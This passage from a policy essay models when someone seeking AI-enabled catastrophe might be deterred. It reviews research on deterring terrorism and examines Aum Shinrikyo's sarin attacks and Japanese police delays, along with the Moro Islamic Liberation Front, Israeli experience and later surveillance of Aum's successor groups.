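Such a developer may also overestimate his chance of success, and he decides whether to try based on the chance he believes he has. If he believes it is 10 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, he will make the attempt and probably fail. One such person might do little harm. But if a hundred people made the same mistake, each with an independent 1 per cent chance, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. So a government can't rely on a project's difficulty to deter people who underestimate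 it.

### Irrational, or only mistaken?

People who call terrorists irrational often have beliefs like these in mind. Barry Cooper, a sceptic whom Wilner quotes, describes modern terrorists as living in a "second reality" they have constructed themselves. If he is right, working out what they stand to gain or lose seems pointless.

But someone can be badly wrong about the world and still be deterred. A man who believes that a voice has ordered him to break into a laboratory may turn back when he finds a guard at the door. Trager and Zagorcheva quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that "much less than full rationality is needed" for the main lines of deterrence theory to hold. Deterrence only requires that a person become less inclined to act as success gets harder or failure more painful.

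There is also evidence that many apparently irrational acts serve a purpose. Trager and Zagorcheva cite Robert Pape's research on suicide terrorism, which found that groups adopted suicide attacks because they had worked, and used them in organised campaigns to coerce democracies. Even if the bomber dies, the people who sent him expect their cause to benefit.

This reply works better for groups than for individuals. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that not every individual terrorist chooses means that suit his goals. Wilner notes that a terrorist organisation has to recruit, train, arm and fund its followers, which would be hard for a leader who ignored all consequences. A lone actor has no followers to manage, and if AI agents help him, he might never need a plan that makes sense to other people.

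### Finding someone to punish

Sceptics also argue that terrorists have no "return address". A threat to retaliate against Moscow was credible because its location was known, but there is no single place to bomb when an organisation's members are hidden across a dozen cities. In the model, this lowers q, the chance of catching the developer after a failure. If q fell from 90 to 10 per cent, his threshold would fall from 4.8 to about 1 per cent.

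Trager and Zagorcheva reply that governments can usually find terrorists if they spend enough looking for them, and that the prospect of arrest deters many criminals even though the police don't catch every one. A company training a frontier model would be easy to find, but someone running a stolen copy might not be, especially if his attempt had failed without anyone noticing.

### What later research has added

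All of this is hard to test, because an attack that never happens leaves little evidence of why it didn't. Wilner quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that history doesn't usually record "the dirty deeds that were deterred". We can't infer from the lack of an AI catastrophe so far whether anyone has considered causing one and decided against it.

Some sceptics came to argue instead that the United States could deter terrorists if it were willing to be cruel enough, but that its humanity holds it back. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, American Values*, calls the claim that terrorists cannot be deterred "reductionist", but accuses defenders of deterrence of ignoring how brutal the threats would have to be. Trager and Zagorcheva mention threats against terrorists' families and communities, but think these would often win the terrorists more support. A threat to kill an omnicidal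 developer's family would also add little, because he already wants them dead along with everyone else, although he might still not want to see them suffer first.

*Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* (Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues, 2023) seemed for a time to have measured the effect of more ordinary punishments. It covered 28 European Union countries from 2006 to 2021 and reported that terrorism fell after increases in arrests and convictions, but not after increases in sentence length. If that were right, governments should put their effort into catching people, and the model would be wrong to treat a doubled sentence as equivalent to a doubled chance of arrest.

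The result did not hold up when Fitzgerald (2024) checked the data in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*. The study's main measure of terrorism should have been zero wherever there had been no attacks, but he found that it took 292 different values in those cases. He estimated that 57 per cent of the observations were usable only because the researchers had filled in missing figures without saying so. When he reran the analysis, the effects were at least 77.7 per cent smaller than the published ones. When he also removed the filled-in figures and made other corrections, he found no statistically significant effect of arrests, charges, convictions or sentences. The study therefore provides no reliable evidence either way on whether arrests deter terrorists.

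*Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025) compares several settings and warns that a finding of deterrence or backlash in one may not apply elsewhere. Evidence about ordinary terrorists would also be only a rough guide to people who want everyone dead.

*Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) is the most optimistic of the recent assessments. It reviews about two decades of research and concludes that this research refutes the critics. Sin's main advice is to be precise about the aim. A government may want to deter terrorism as a tactic, so that a group avoids a certain kind of attack or target, or as a strategy, so that the group gives up violence altogether. Killing terrorists is not deterrence in either case, although it may influence the ones who are left.

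Under Sin's distinction, a government might deter an omnicidal developer from a tactic, such as stealing weights from a well-guarded laboratory, but he might then look for another route. Wilner describes how, after airport security made it harder to carry blades and shoe bombs onto planes, plotters in 2006 planned to use liquid explosives. Similarly, a developer who gave up on stealing the weights could wait for another company to publish a model that was nearly as good.

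Deterring him from violence as a strategy would be harder still. Sin argues that a government must show people a clear alternative to violence that they would prefer. For someone who wants humanity gone, the closest such alternative is persuading people to stop having children. He is already free to do that, so a government has no concession to offer him.

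## Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese police, 1989 to 1995

Aum Shinrikyo is a real case, unlike the developer and numbers invented for these calculations. Its leader believed that the world was about to end, decided to hasten the end, and spent millions of dollars on weapons to do so. Japan had a large police force and the death penalty, but for most of the period from 1989 to 1995 hardly anyone threatened Aum. This limits what the case can show about whether threats work on such people.

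### From saving everyone to saving its own

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. The fullest account of what followed is *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of the American study *Aum Shinrikyo*, which draws on interviews with former members, some of whom were awaiting execution. Asahara at first taught his students not to kill. He predicted a catastrophe but said that spiritual practice could prevent it if at least 30,000 people gave up their families and possessions to join him. By the end of 1988, 117 had done so. Around the time Aum opened a commune near Mount Fuji in August 1988, he stopped talking about saving the world and began to talk about saving Aum's members.

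Aum first committed murder to protect a cover-up. In September 1988 a member accidentally drowned during a religious exercise. Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion, so Asahara's inner circle agreed to burn the body and keep quiet. When the dead man's friend decided to leave a few months later, Asahara feared that he would go to the police and had him strangled. Asahara preached a religious justification for killing, which he called *poa*, only after this murder, in April 1989. He taught that an enlightened person who killed someone accumulating bad karma would be helping him, because the victim would be reborn somewhere better instead of going to hell.

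That year Asahara decided to bring about Armageddon instead of waiting for it, but first he tried politics. Aum ran 25 candidates in the parliamentary election of February 1990, and he reasoned that defeat would be a sign from heaven to proceed. He won 1,783 votes out of about 500,000. The campaign cost around $7 million, and many members who had left the commune to canvass preferred ordinary life and didn't come back. Asahara concluded that the public was not worth saving and told his lieutenants to obtain a biological weapon.

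Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats this election defeat as the apparent trigger for Aum's change from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. In Danzig and colleagues' chronology, Asahara had already decided to start it in 1989, and the election only delayed him. Either way, he expected his followers to survive and himself to rule. That makes Aum an apocalyptic group rather than an omnicidal one, which would want everyone dead.

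### The Sakamoto family

The Tokyo government at first refused to recognise Aum as a religion, because parents had complained that it was taking in their under-age children. It gave way in August 1989, after members confronted officials, demonstrated, and threatened to sue the governor. Recognition brought tax advantages and legal protection from state interference. Schreiber (2026) recalls in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth’s deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?* that Aum started more than 60 lawsuits in the 18 months after recognition, and that reporters who wrote about its behaviour often had to defend themselves in court. Some who tried to investigate were physically attacked.

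In October 1989 a weekly magazine began a seven-part series on Aum's treatment of its members. Hundreds of calls came in from families, who formed an association and hired Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a human rights lawyer. Aum had been charging recruits thousands of dollars to drink Asahara's blood, citing a university test, and Sakamoto soon found that the test had never taken place. He seems to have wanted fairly modest changes, such as an end to the more dangerous exercises. On 31 October he met Aum's representatives and told them at the end of the meeting that he would go public. In the early hours of 4 November, Asahara's men broke into his home and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son.

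Relatives found an Aum badge and Sakamoto's untouched wallet in the flat. The police took 16 days to visit Aum, and by then Asahara was in Germany with several senior members, including some of the killers. A follower also tipped off the police. A review of *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a 2025 book by the official who later oversaw the Aum investigation, suggests that the police might have prevented the later killings if they had been determined to solve this case. In the spring of 1995 the Sakamotos were still officially missing.

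### What the police knew, and when

Takashi Kakimi, who wrote that book, took over the Criminal Affairs Bureau of Japan's National Police Agency in September 1993. He said almost nothing in public about the case for nearly three decades. His account needs some care because he is explaining delays for which he was partly responsible, though he blames himself as well as the system. He told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not regard Aum as dangerous when he started the job.

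On 27 June 1994 Aum released sarin, a nerve agent, in a residential part of Matsumoto. Its targets were judges who were about to rule on a land dispute that Aum expected to lose. The attack succeeded in a narrow sense, since, according to Schreiber, one of the three judges went to hospital and the court postponed its ruling indefinitely. The local police focused on an innocent man who lived nearby because they had found weedkiller in his house, even though he was a victim himself.

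Other officers were finding evidence that pointed to Aum. By early August investigators knew that the casualties included a judge in a case about Aum, and that a company linked to Aum had bought chemicals that could be used to make sarin. Police in Kanagawa, still investigating the Sakamotos' disappearance, found a mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter printed before the attack. At the end of September they passed on a complaint that fumes had killed vegetation near Aum's compound in the village of Kamikuishiki, by Mount Fuji. On 7 October the National Police Agency ordered soil samples. Schreiber describes a detective collecting them disguised as a hiker picking wild vegetables.

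On 16 November the agency's laboratory reported that the soil contained residue from sarin, which gave the police good reason to connect Aum with the Matsumoto attack. According to Kakimi's account in The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), his bureau drew up a plan nine days later that called for 600 investigators. Within two to three months, police would search Aum's premises over the confinement of a former nurse, and then search more widely over the confinement of an innkeeper.

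On 15 December, Kakimi met the head of the agency and other senior officers to discuss it. After an hour they decided a search would be premature, because they didn't yet understand enough of the details. Three days earlier, Aum had used another nerve agent to kill a 28-year-old office worker it suspected of informing for the police.

On 1 January 1995 the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, reported the soil result on its front page. Three days later Aum attacked the head of the families' association, who survived. On 24 February Kakimi's bureau finally decided to search in early March, now with about 3,000 investigators. On 28 February Aum members abducted an employee of a notary's office in Tokyo, who died in captivity. The Tokyo police then joined the investigation.

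At a meeting on 17 March the two forces more or less settled on 22 March for the raid. But the Tokyo police wanted to search the Tokyo premises early, while the national agency wanted to search everywhere at once. Senior officers met again on Sunday 19 March and still could not agree. Kakimi planned to settle the matter on 20 March. During that morning's rush hour, five Aum members released sarin on trains running through Kasumigaseki, the station nearest the police headquarters.

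The attack killed 14 people. Older accounts give 12 or 13, and Japan's Ministry of Justice counts 13 plus a victim who died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness. The Asahi Shimbun puts the injured at more than 6,000. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, on its page *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, gives more than 5,800, the number who received payments under a compensation law. Danzig and colleagues think that probably only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm. For the Matsumoto attack, most sources now give eight deaths, though some give seven, and injury counts range from the official 140 to more than 600 in the press.

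### Why the police waited

Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer who has represented the subway victims, told Japanese Ministry of Justice officials in November 2025 that the authorities had run into "four walls". These were Aum's status as a religion, the boundaries between police forces, the divisions inside each organisation and unfamiliarity with chemical weapons. Kakimi adds the danger to his officers and a lack of evidence. Some of these obstacles mattered more than others, and some mattered only at certain times.

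Deference to religion explains the early years best. Nakamura thinks officials remembered the state's persecution of another religious movement, Omoto, before the Second World War, and did not want to be accused of repeating it. But Aum was never completely immune. In October 1990 police searched one of its sites and arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase. By November 1994 Kakimi's bureau was willing to send in 600 investigators, and he did not cite religious freedom when he explained the delay that followed to The Asahi Shimbun.

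The boundaries between forces did more harm in the last months. Only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa police had cases that allowed them to investigate Aum. The Tokyo police had the people and equipment for a big search but no Aum case until the abduction on 28 February. Kakimi's bureau had decided four days before the abduction to search in early March, however, so the Tokyo police's lack of a case does not fully explain the delay. Once they joined, the date slipped to 22 March and the two forces began to argue about where to search first. Their involvement may have delayed the search as much as it helped speed it up.

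The Tokyo police might also have had a case against Aum much earlier. In the summer of 1993, residents of the Kameido district complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around an Aum building. Aum was spraying from the roof what it hoped was a biological weapon. Bleek reports that police took samples but nobody tested them until after the subway attack, even though no boundary between police forces prevented the test.

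The police had good reason to fear for their officers. Kakimi's colleagues believed that raiding a nerve agent plant could get people killed, and they would have had to borrow protective clothing from the Defense Agency. After the Matsumoto attack, Tokyo police commanders had told their equipment section to prepare for a similar one in the capital. According to the memoir of an officer in that section, 神正三, the resulting 64 protective suits arrived on 18 March 1995, almost nine months later. Interviews by Danzig and colleagues suggest that the danger in December was even greater than the police knew. Aum then had about three times as much sarin as it later made for the subway attack, and much of it was purer.

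The police's lack of protective suits was a good reason to prepare quickly but a weaker reason to wait, because subway passengers had no suits either.

The police also lacked evidence, though they had some choice about how much they needed. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so the soil result alone could not support a prosecution. Investigators had to find some other crime, and Kakimi says they lacked the evidence to arrest anyone in the two confinement cases. They eventually used a warrant for the Tokyo abduction, in which a fingerprint pointed to an Aum member. Kakimi now thinks they could have searched first and completed the investigations later, because they already suspected there was sarin on the premises.

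The remaining explanation is that the police failed to imagine what Aum might do. "We didn't expect an attack," Kakimi told The Japan Times. Local officers had the same problem. When the head of the families' association collapsed in January 1995, they thought he had tried to kill himself with pesticide, although Nakamura points out that he lived in a fashionable part of central Tokyo, where residents have little need for pesticide.

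But in the same month an American weapons specialist, Kyle Olson, warned in a Japanese magazine that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable to poison gas. The commanders who ordered the suits had also foreseen an attack in the capital. A few days before 20 March, the police heard that Aum expected a raid on the 22nd and might do something in response. Takaji Kunimatsu, who headed the National Police Agency at the time, revealed this in an interview reported in WWRN's *Aum tip preceded attack* (2010). He said that the information was not specific enough and that sending out officers as a precaution "was not an option". His interviewer, Shizue Takahashi, who had lost her husband in the attack, replied that the police already knew Aum had sarin, so they could have guessed what it might use.

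The police's belief that little would happen while they waited was probably the main cause of the fatal delay. Weak evidence, a lack of protective suits and quarrels between forces were all reasons to wait, and this belief made waiting seem safe. The officers at the December meeting seem to have considered mainly the risks of a raid. If they had expected another attack like the one in Matsumoto, they would also have had to weigh the risks of leaving Aum alone.

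### Was Aum ever deterred?

The police never tried to deter Aum from building weapons, because for most of the period they didn't know it was building any. But they accidentally frightened the group several times, and so did the press.

| When | What alarmed Aum | What Aum did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1990 | Police arrested three leaders over a land purchase | Dismantled its weapons facilities and removed the traces | It took up biological weapons again in 1992 |
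| Summer 1993 | Neighbours complained about a smell and police came to ask questions | Stopped spraying in Kameido and moved the work to the country | It was spraying in Tokyo again within weeks |
| January 1995 | A newspaper reported sarin residue near its compound | Destroyed most of its chemical weapons and hid equipment | It made more sarin in March |
| March 1995 | It learned that a raid was coming | Attacked the subway | Police raided it two days later |

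The first of these episodes is the most encouraging. Aum had bought land in the village of Namino through a front company and was building a chemical weapons plant there. The police knew nothing about the plant, but made arrests while investigating an irregular land deal. Aum's leaders took the arrests to mean that a full search was coming, and they cleared the site. Nobody confiscated anything. The leaders gave up the plant because they feared what would happen if the police found it, so the police had achieved deterrence by punishment without knowing it.

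Practical obstacles, as well as fear, held Aum back. The arrested leaders spent about 50 days in custody. The village cut off the commune's telephone, water and sewerage, shops refused to sell it food, and the lawsuits dragged on. Aum's leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, so these problems left them little time for it. An organisation with a separate weapons staff might have carried on. Some of the pause was therefore closer to prevention than deterrence, but the surviving evidence doesn't show how much.

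The arrests also had a downside. According to a leaflet from Japan's Ministry of Justice, Aum saw both its election defeat and the police action as oppression by the state. Asahara had been telling his followers that powerful enemies were out to destroy them, and the actions of the police and angry villagers appeared to confirm it.

No particular event seems to have ended the lull. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and one of the weapons makers, told Danzig and colleagues that everything the group did depended on Asahara's mood. If he was right, a threat that worked in 1990 could stop working by 1992 even if it were just as severe.

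Danzig and colleagues conclude that fear of the police changed Aum's tactics considerably but not its strategy, and they found no sign that the risk of being caught or punished affected its commitment to getting these weapons. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports their judgement that the police pursuit was "remarkably lax", yet enough to make Aum shelve its programmes several times. This matches Sin's distinction between deterring a tactic and deterring violence altogether. Aum abandoned a building, a district and a stockpile, but it kept returning to its plan despite repeated technical failures.

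Three explanations have been suggested for why the risk of punishment didn't weigh more with Aum's leaders. The police may have been so passive that the leaders saw little to fear, the leaders may have been reckless, or they may have been sure that heaven was on their side. If they ignored the risk because it was small, firmer policing from 1989 might have deterred them. If religious certainty made them indifferent to it, firmer policing could only have stopped them physically.

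Bleek favours the first explanation. He describes Aum as "emboldened at the lack of consequences for its earlier actions" and thinks a firm response to small crimes may make larger ones less likely. Aum's history partly supports him. The group hid a death, killed a witness, killed a lawyer's family and gassed a neighbourhood, and each time got away with it for months or years. But the pattern would look much the same if Asahara had been growing more violent for reasons of his own, and there is no way to test whether better police work in 1989 would have changed what followed.

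Nakamura's conversations with former members suggest the opposite. He says all of them were certain of life after death and feared hell more than dying. They believed Asahara could save them from hell, so he could threaten them with something they feared more than execution by a court.

Asahara also used the death penalty, which should have deterred the Sakamoto murders, to keep the killers from leaving Aum. A few days after the murders, he called them together, and an aide read out the law on such crimes, which were punishable by death. Nobody mentioned Sakamoto by name, but from then on each man knew that the others could send him to the gallows and that leaving Aum would not make him safe. Because the men already faced execution, the law could threaten little further punishment if they killed again, which is an extreme form of the problem of marginal deterrence.

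Asahara may have believed that the world was ending, but he behaved like someone who wanted to stay out of prison, which suggests that threats could influence him. He hid bodies, had evidence destroyed and took trouble to keep the police away.

Aum is a counterexample to the claim that people who want to bring about the end of the world ignore the police. We can't tell from this case how often such people would respond to pressure, or how much it would take, because nobody kept Aum under steady pressure. Aum is also a poor guide to how an omnicidal actor working alone would behave, because it had a leader and land to protect and expected to be in charge in the future.

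### The raid Aum was expecting

By March 1995 Aum could tell without a spy that a raid was likely. On the 16th a weekly magazine quoted an unnamed security official who said that the police were preparing a major raid, which would probably take place by early May. But Kunimatsu's tip was that Aum expected the raid on the 22nd, a date the police had only just chosen. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara learned of the likely raid on 18 March, one day after the meeting that chose the date. Kakimi discloses in his book that six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police. This doesn't prove that one of them passed on the date, but such a leak would explain how Asahara got it so quickly.

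At their trials, many members testified that Asahara had told them to attack the subway to disrupt the raid. Danzig and colleagues think he probably also wanted to fulfil his own prophecy and create an opening to seize power. These motives are compatible, but only the first explains why he acted that weekend.

A raid is a form of prevention, and the police did not mean this one as a threat. Once Asahara knew about it, though, it had the effect of a threat that he could not avert by holding back, because police were going to search his buildings on Wednesday whatever he did on Monday. He was in the position of a Cold War power that expected to be attacked. In 1990 Aum's leaders had thought they could avoid the worst by clearing out the plant. By March 1995, an abduction had been traced to one of their members and the soil result was in the newspapers, so cleaning up was no longer likely to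 save them.

Still, the expected raid may only have brought forward a mass attack that would have happened anyway. Aum had built a factory to produce sarin by the tonne, and although it never worked properly, Nakagawa believed that the group would have succeeded within a few years. Aum made the sarin it used on 20 March in a hurry, and it was about half as pure as the Matsumoto sarin. Danzig and colleagues think a fully prepared attack would have been far more destructive. On that view, pressure from the police and the press helped to provoke the attack but also made it less deadly.

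It would have been better to raid Aum before it expected a raid. Nakagawa recalled that Aum's leaders had assumed the press would eventually find out about the sarin, but that the story of 1 January came sooner than they expected. A raid in the second half of November or in December would therefore probably have surprised them. It would also have sent officers in borrowed protective clothing into buildings that held far more nerve agent than Aum had in March. The police avoided that risk, but gave Asahara eleven weeks' warning between the newspaper story and his attack.

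## Threatening the cause, the legacy and the group's survival

In 1990 Aum's leaders abandoned a half-built weapons plant because they expected the police to search it. People who were certain of life after death had little reason to fear execution, but a search could have taken away their leader and ruined their plan for the end of the world. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that people who would die for a goal can still hold back "out of fear for their cause", and that the most committed are often the least willing to put that cause at risk.

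### What they could still lose

A threat to the cause is a threat to make a group's goal harder to reach. A government can often carry it out without finding any of the group's members, for example by sending money and weapons to the group's opponents. But the threat works only if the group thinks it has some chance of reaching its goal and believes the government will hold back if the group complies. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that Egypt's success in crushing Islamic Jihad may have led militants such as Ayman al-Zawahiri to give up on Egypt and join bin Laden's global campaign.

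Threatening an extremist's legacy means threatening him with disgrace. Governments are badly placed to do this, because he may take their contempt as a compliment. The threat is more credible from people whose respect he wants. Someone trying to kill everyone would need to fear disgrace only if he failed, because success would leave nobody to remember him.

A government can threaten a group's survival by threatening to break up the organisation, for instance by arresting its leaders or seizing its property. To make the threat credible, the government has to show that it can find those leaders and that property, and that it will let the group exist if the group complies.

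### Counting the chances he would lose

The earlier model treated the developer's attempt as the only one he would ever make. He went ahead if pV > (1 − p)qL + K. Now suppose that if the police catch him, he also loses future chances worth F to him. He goes ahead only if

pV > (1 − p)q(L + F) + K

Moving the terms that contain p to the left gives

p[V + q(L + F)] > q(L + F) + K

so the chance of success above which he goes ahead is

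p* = (q(L + F) + K) / (V + q(L + F))

An F of 200 is roughly what one later attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success would be worth to him. With that F and the same V = 1000, q = 0.9, L = 50 and K = 5, q(L + F) is 225 and p* is 230/1225, or about 19 per cent. Without the lost chances, p* was about 4.8 per cent.

This threat also works better than prison against a fanatic. If the developer valued the catastrophe a thousand times as much, prison alone would deter him only if his chance of success were below 0.005 per cent. But his later attempt would also be worth a thousand times as much to him, so the threat of losing it would still deter him if his chance of success were below about 15 per cent.

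But he is only waiting. Trager and Zagorcheva call this "temporary deterrence" and warn that a group may use the quiet to prepare a bigger attack while the government grows complacent. The delay is useful if the government uses it to find him or improve its defences. With AI, the delay could also give him time to get a more capable model.

### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

Trager and Zagorcheva test these ideas mainly on a rebel group with much more ordinary aims, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which fought for self-rule for the Muslims of the southern Philippines. The group kept fighting after the army overran its main base in 2000. It had also let foreign jihadists train in its camps and had links with al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, a militant network in South-East Asia.

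The Front had something to lose, because the Philippine government was willing to negotiate over self-rule and the United States had little stake in the matter. After September 11, the two governments threatened to have the Front put on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations, which would have made it harder to raise money abroad. American officials also warned that its region would lose $30 million in aid if the Front didn't cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiah. In November 2002 the Front promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence on kidnappers, including some of its own former members.

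Force had achieved less against Abu Sayyaf, a neighbouring group. A joint American and Philippine operation in 2002 killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived and the violence moved to another island.

The timing makes it hard to tell which threat influenced the Front. The press reported the warning about aid in October 2003, nearly a year after the Front made its promise, so that warning can't explain the promise, though the threat of listing might. Peace talks had also started before September 11, and Trager and Zagorcheva concede that they can only speculate about why the talks later improved.

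They wrote before the Front and the government reached a full peace agreement in 2014. According to ABC News' *Former Muslim rebels lead results in first election* (2026), the rebels agreed to disarm in return for a larger and better-funded autonomous region, and the government promised to help 40,000 fighters return to civilian life. The Front led an appointed interim government from 2019. After four postponements, the region elected its own parliament in September 2026, and two rival parties linked to the Front won 61 of the 80 seats.

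The deal has held for twelve years, but neither side has finished carrying it out. *An historic poll puts peace to the test in the Philippines* (Engelbrecht, 2026) describes high tension inside the movement, whose chairman the national government replaced as the region's chief minister in 2025. *Marcos meets MILF leaders to advance peace process in BARMM* (Guay, 2026) reports that the two sides now aim to complete the last phase of disarmament in 2027.

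Trager and Zagorcheva point out that releasing prisoners as a concession gives a government no leverage over a highly motivated group, because the group doesn't much fear their recapture. Concessions such as aid and self-government do give it leverage, because the government can take them away again.

### Israel's temporary successes

*Deterring Terrorists* (Bar, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion from Israel's experience. Bar, who spent 30 years in Israeli intelligence, argues that a group becomes easier to deter as it acquires the things a state has, such as territory and institutions, because its leaders get used to them and want to keep them. He also thinks nationalist groups are more pragmatic than religious ones, because nationalist groups need a living population to govern.

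In 2003 Israel killed a series of senior Palestinian militants, and every activist had to consider that he might be killed on his next journey. Bar says this eventually led the leaders to suspend suicide attacks. But the killings also disrupted their chains of command, which made it harder for the surviving leaders to enforce a decision to stop.

Bar thinks terrorist groups judge a threat mainly by what the state has done recently. Threats the state doesn't carry out make it look weak, and the effect of even a successful show of force wears off. He calls the deterrence Israel achieved "temporary and fragile", and later events support his view. Hamas had governed Gaza since 2007, so it had territory to lose, and many Israeli officials believed it was deterred. But it attacked Israel in October 2023.

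### Why the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord surrendered

The Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, a white supremacist group in the hills of Arkansas, came closer than the Moro Front or Hamas to seeking the end of the world. It expected American society to collapse in a final war, and its members had trained for battle and stockpiled poison to use against cities. In April 1985 federal and state officers surrounded the group's compound with a warrant for its leader, James Ellison. He surrendered after four days, without a battle.

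The FBI had brought enough force to be certain of winning, but its commander, Danny Coulson, chose to negotiate. He talked at length with Ellison's deputy, Kerry Noble, and let Robert Millar, an older preacher whom Ellison respected, go in to advise Ellison. A battle would probably have killed many of the women and children who lived there. Surrender meant prison for some of the men, but everyone would live. Millar's involvement may also have let Ellison feel that he was taking advice from a fellow believer and not just obeying the government.

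This looks like a successful threat to the group's survival, combined with an offer its members could believe. But Ellison may simply have been afraid to die, and although the offer saved the members, the organisation soon fell apart. In 1993 the Branch Davidians, another armed group expecting the end times, held out for 51 days in a similar siege near Waco, Texas, and more than 70 of them died when their building burned down during an FBI assault. That siege had begun with a gun battle that killed people on both sides, so the Davidians had less reason to trust a promise of safety.

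### Aum's successors under surveillance

Aum also survived as an organisation, in reduced form. After the subway attack, police arrested more than 200 members and froze millions of dollars, according to a 2011 article in The Diplomat. In 1997 a government commission refused to apply an existing anti-subversion law to the group. Parliament passed a new law in 1999 that lets Aum's successors keep meeting but requires them to report their members and assets every three months and to admit inspectors.

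The law affected what Aum said about itself even before the commission applied it. Aum claimed to have "destroyed" its doctrine justifying murder, according to a January 2000 newspaper report reproduced in CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies*. The security agency replied that Aum had announced the changes only to escape the law.

A clearer test came two decades later, when Aleph, the largest successor group, stopped reporting some of its assets in 2020 and stopped reporting altogether in May 2021, according to the agency's *オウム真理教主流派「Aleph」に対する再発防止処分を請求*. That October the agency asked the commission to restrict Aleph's income and use of property. Aleph then filed a report and the agency withdrew the request, according to 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求 9回目 報告事項に金品受け取りの仕組みを追加* (2026). But the agency soon had to ask again, and the commission has since imposed eight six-month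 orders. The latest, in force since 21 September 2026, bars Aleph from using certain premises and from receiving gifts.

Aum Shinrikyo's successor groups have stayed about the same size. Police figures put them at about 1,600 members and 30 sites, according to 溫 (2026), *東京地鐵沙林毒氣事件31年！奧姆真理教竟仍有1600名成員，日本政府第9度申請延長監控*. About fifteen years earlier, the security agency had counted about 1,500 members in Japan and 32 sites. More than 860 people joined in the decade to 2023, according to Jiji Press' *Aum Shinrikyo Successors Continue to Gain New Young Members*.

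Aleph and a smaller group around Misako Yamada still openly profess devotion to Asahara. The agency says the third group, Hikari no Wa, conceals its devotion to avoid surveillance. In 2017 a Japanese court cancelled the 2015 surveillance order for one group that had sued, but later orders have covered all three groups. The current order expires on 31 January 2027, and on 2 November 2026 the agency applied to renew surveillance for a ninth time.

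None of these groups has repeated Aum's attacks, but there is no public evidence that anyone in them wanted to attack and held back for fear of the legal consequences. Aum's weapons makers were imprisoned or executed, and inspectors now visit about three times a month, which would make a large weapons programme very hard to hide. Incapacity therefore explains the lack of attacks better than deterrence does. The evidence that the law deterred these groups concerns paperwork, and that effect was temporary.

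### What a successionist could lose

A government has more leverage over a successionist, because he has reason to care whether his system survives and whether it deserves to inherit the world. It can let him build AI under supervision and argue for his views, though it won't promise him the end of humanity. It can then threaten to shut down his project if he becomes reckless.

The engineer described earlier valued the present human world at 0, building at once at 20 and waiting at 60. If fear of a careless rival cut the value of waiting to 10, he would rather build now. But if there were also a 60 per cent chance that inspectors would close a reckless project before it finished, building now would be worth only 8, and he would wait. If the inspectors watched his rival too, waiting would become even more attractive.

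As in the Philippines, it matters whether the government can take back what it has allowed. It can withdraw permission to use a data centre, but it can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Threatening to delete a developer's system would also do little to deter him if he had hidden a copy.

Disgrace could also matter to a successionist. If a reckless project killed thousands of people and then failed, the public would probably turn against the whole idea of machine successors. He can see this without any government threatening him. He might also fear for his career and funding. But if he were sure that his system was safe, he would not expect such a disaster.

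A government cannot deter an omnicidal actor by threatening to take back something it has granted him, because it has nothing to grant him. He might fear losing the chance to try again, but no sensible government would promise to preserve that chance.

### When the threat makes things worse

All of these threats can backfire if the actor expects to lose everything anyway. Suppose the developer in the model thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the police will arrest him even if he does nothing. Waiting now has an expected cost of 225, the same as certain failure would cost him in punishment and lost chances. He therefore goes ahead if

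1000p − 225(1 − p) − 5 > −225

which simplifies to p > 5/1225. His threshold falls from about 19 per cent to 0.4 per cent. That is slightly lower than if there were no police at all, because success would now save him from the prison he expects. Asahara was in much the same position when he learned of the coming raid in March 1995.

A government could create this incentive by accident. If it announced in June that it would secure every large data centre by January, someone planning to misuse one would have a reason to act before then. A successionist who believed officials were coming to delete a conscious machine might release copies to save it. Officials could reduce that danger by credibly promising to store the system securely instead of deleting it.

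An actor who seeks martyrdom poses a different problem, because he may see defeat as an achievement. Bar explains that a jihadist proves his faith by fighting against impossible odds, and that a movement that expects the end of days stops making practical calculations about power. Killing a leader may not damage his legacy either. Japan hanged Asahara in July 2018, and two and a half years later the commission that oversees surveillance of his followers found that their activities had not changed.

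Punishing a whole community in the hope that it will restrain its extremists may backfire. Bar describes a proposal, which Israel never seriously considered, to cut off Gaza's electricity for an hour each time someone there fired a rocket. He judges that pressure on the population has had only modest success. Trager and Zagorcheva think that killing large numbers of civilians turns moderates into radicals, and that broad crackdowns can unite groups that had little in common. For example, after Western governments froze its foreign assets, the communist New People's Army in the Philippines announced that it would join forces with the Moro Front.

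A government that treated everyone with successionist opinions as a suspect would risk the same mistake. Most of these people have no plan to hurt anybody, and some might be the first to notice a colleague who did. They would have less reason to report that colleague if they expected the government to close their own laboratories too.

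## Making success look hopeless

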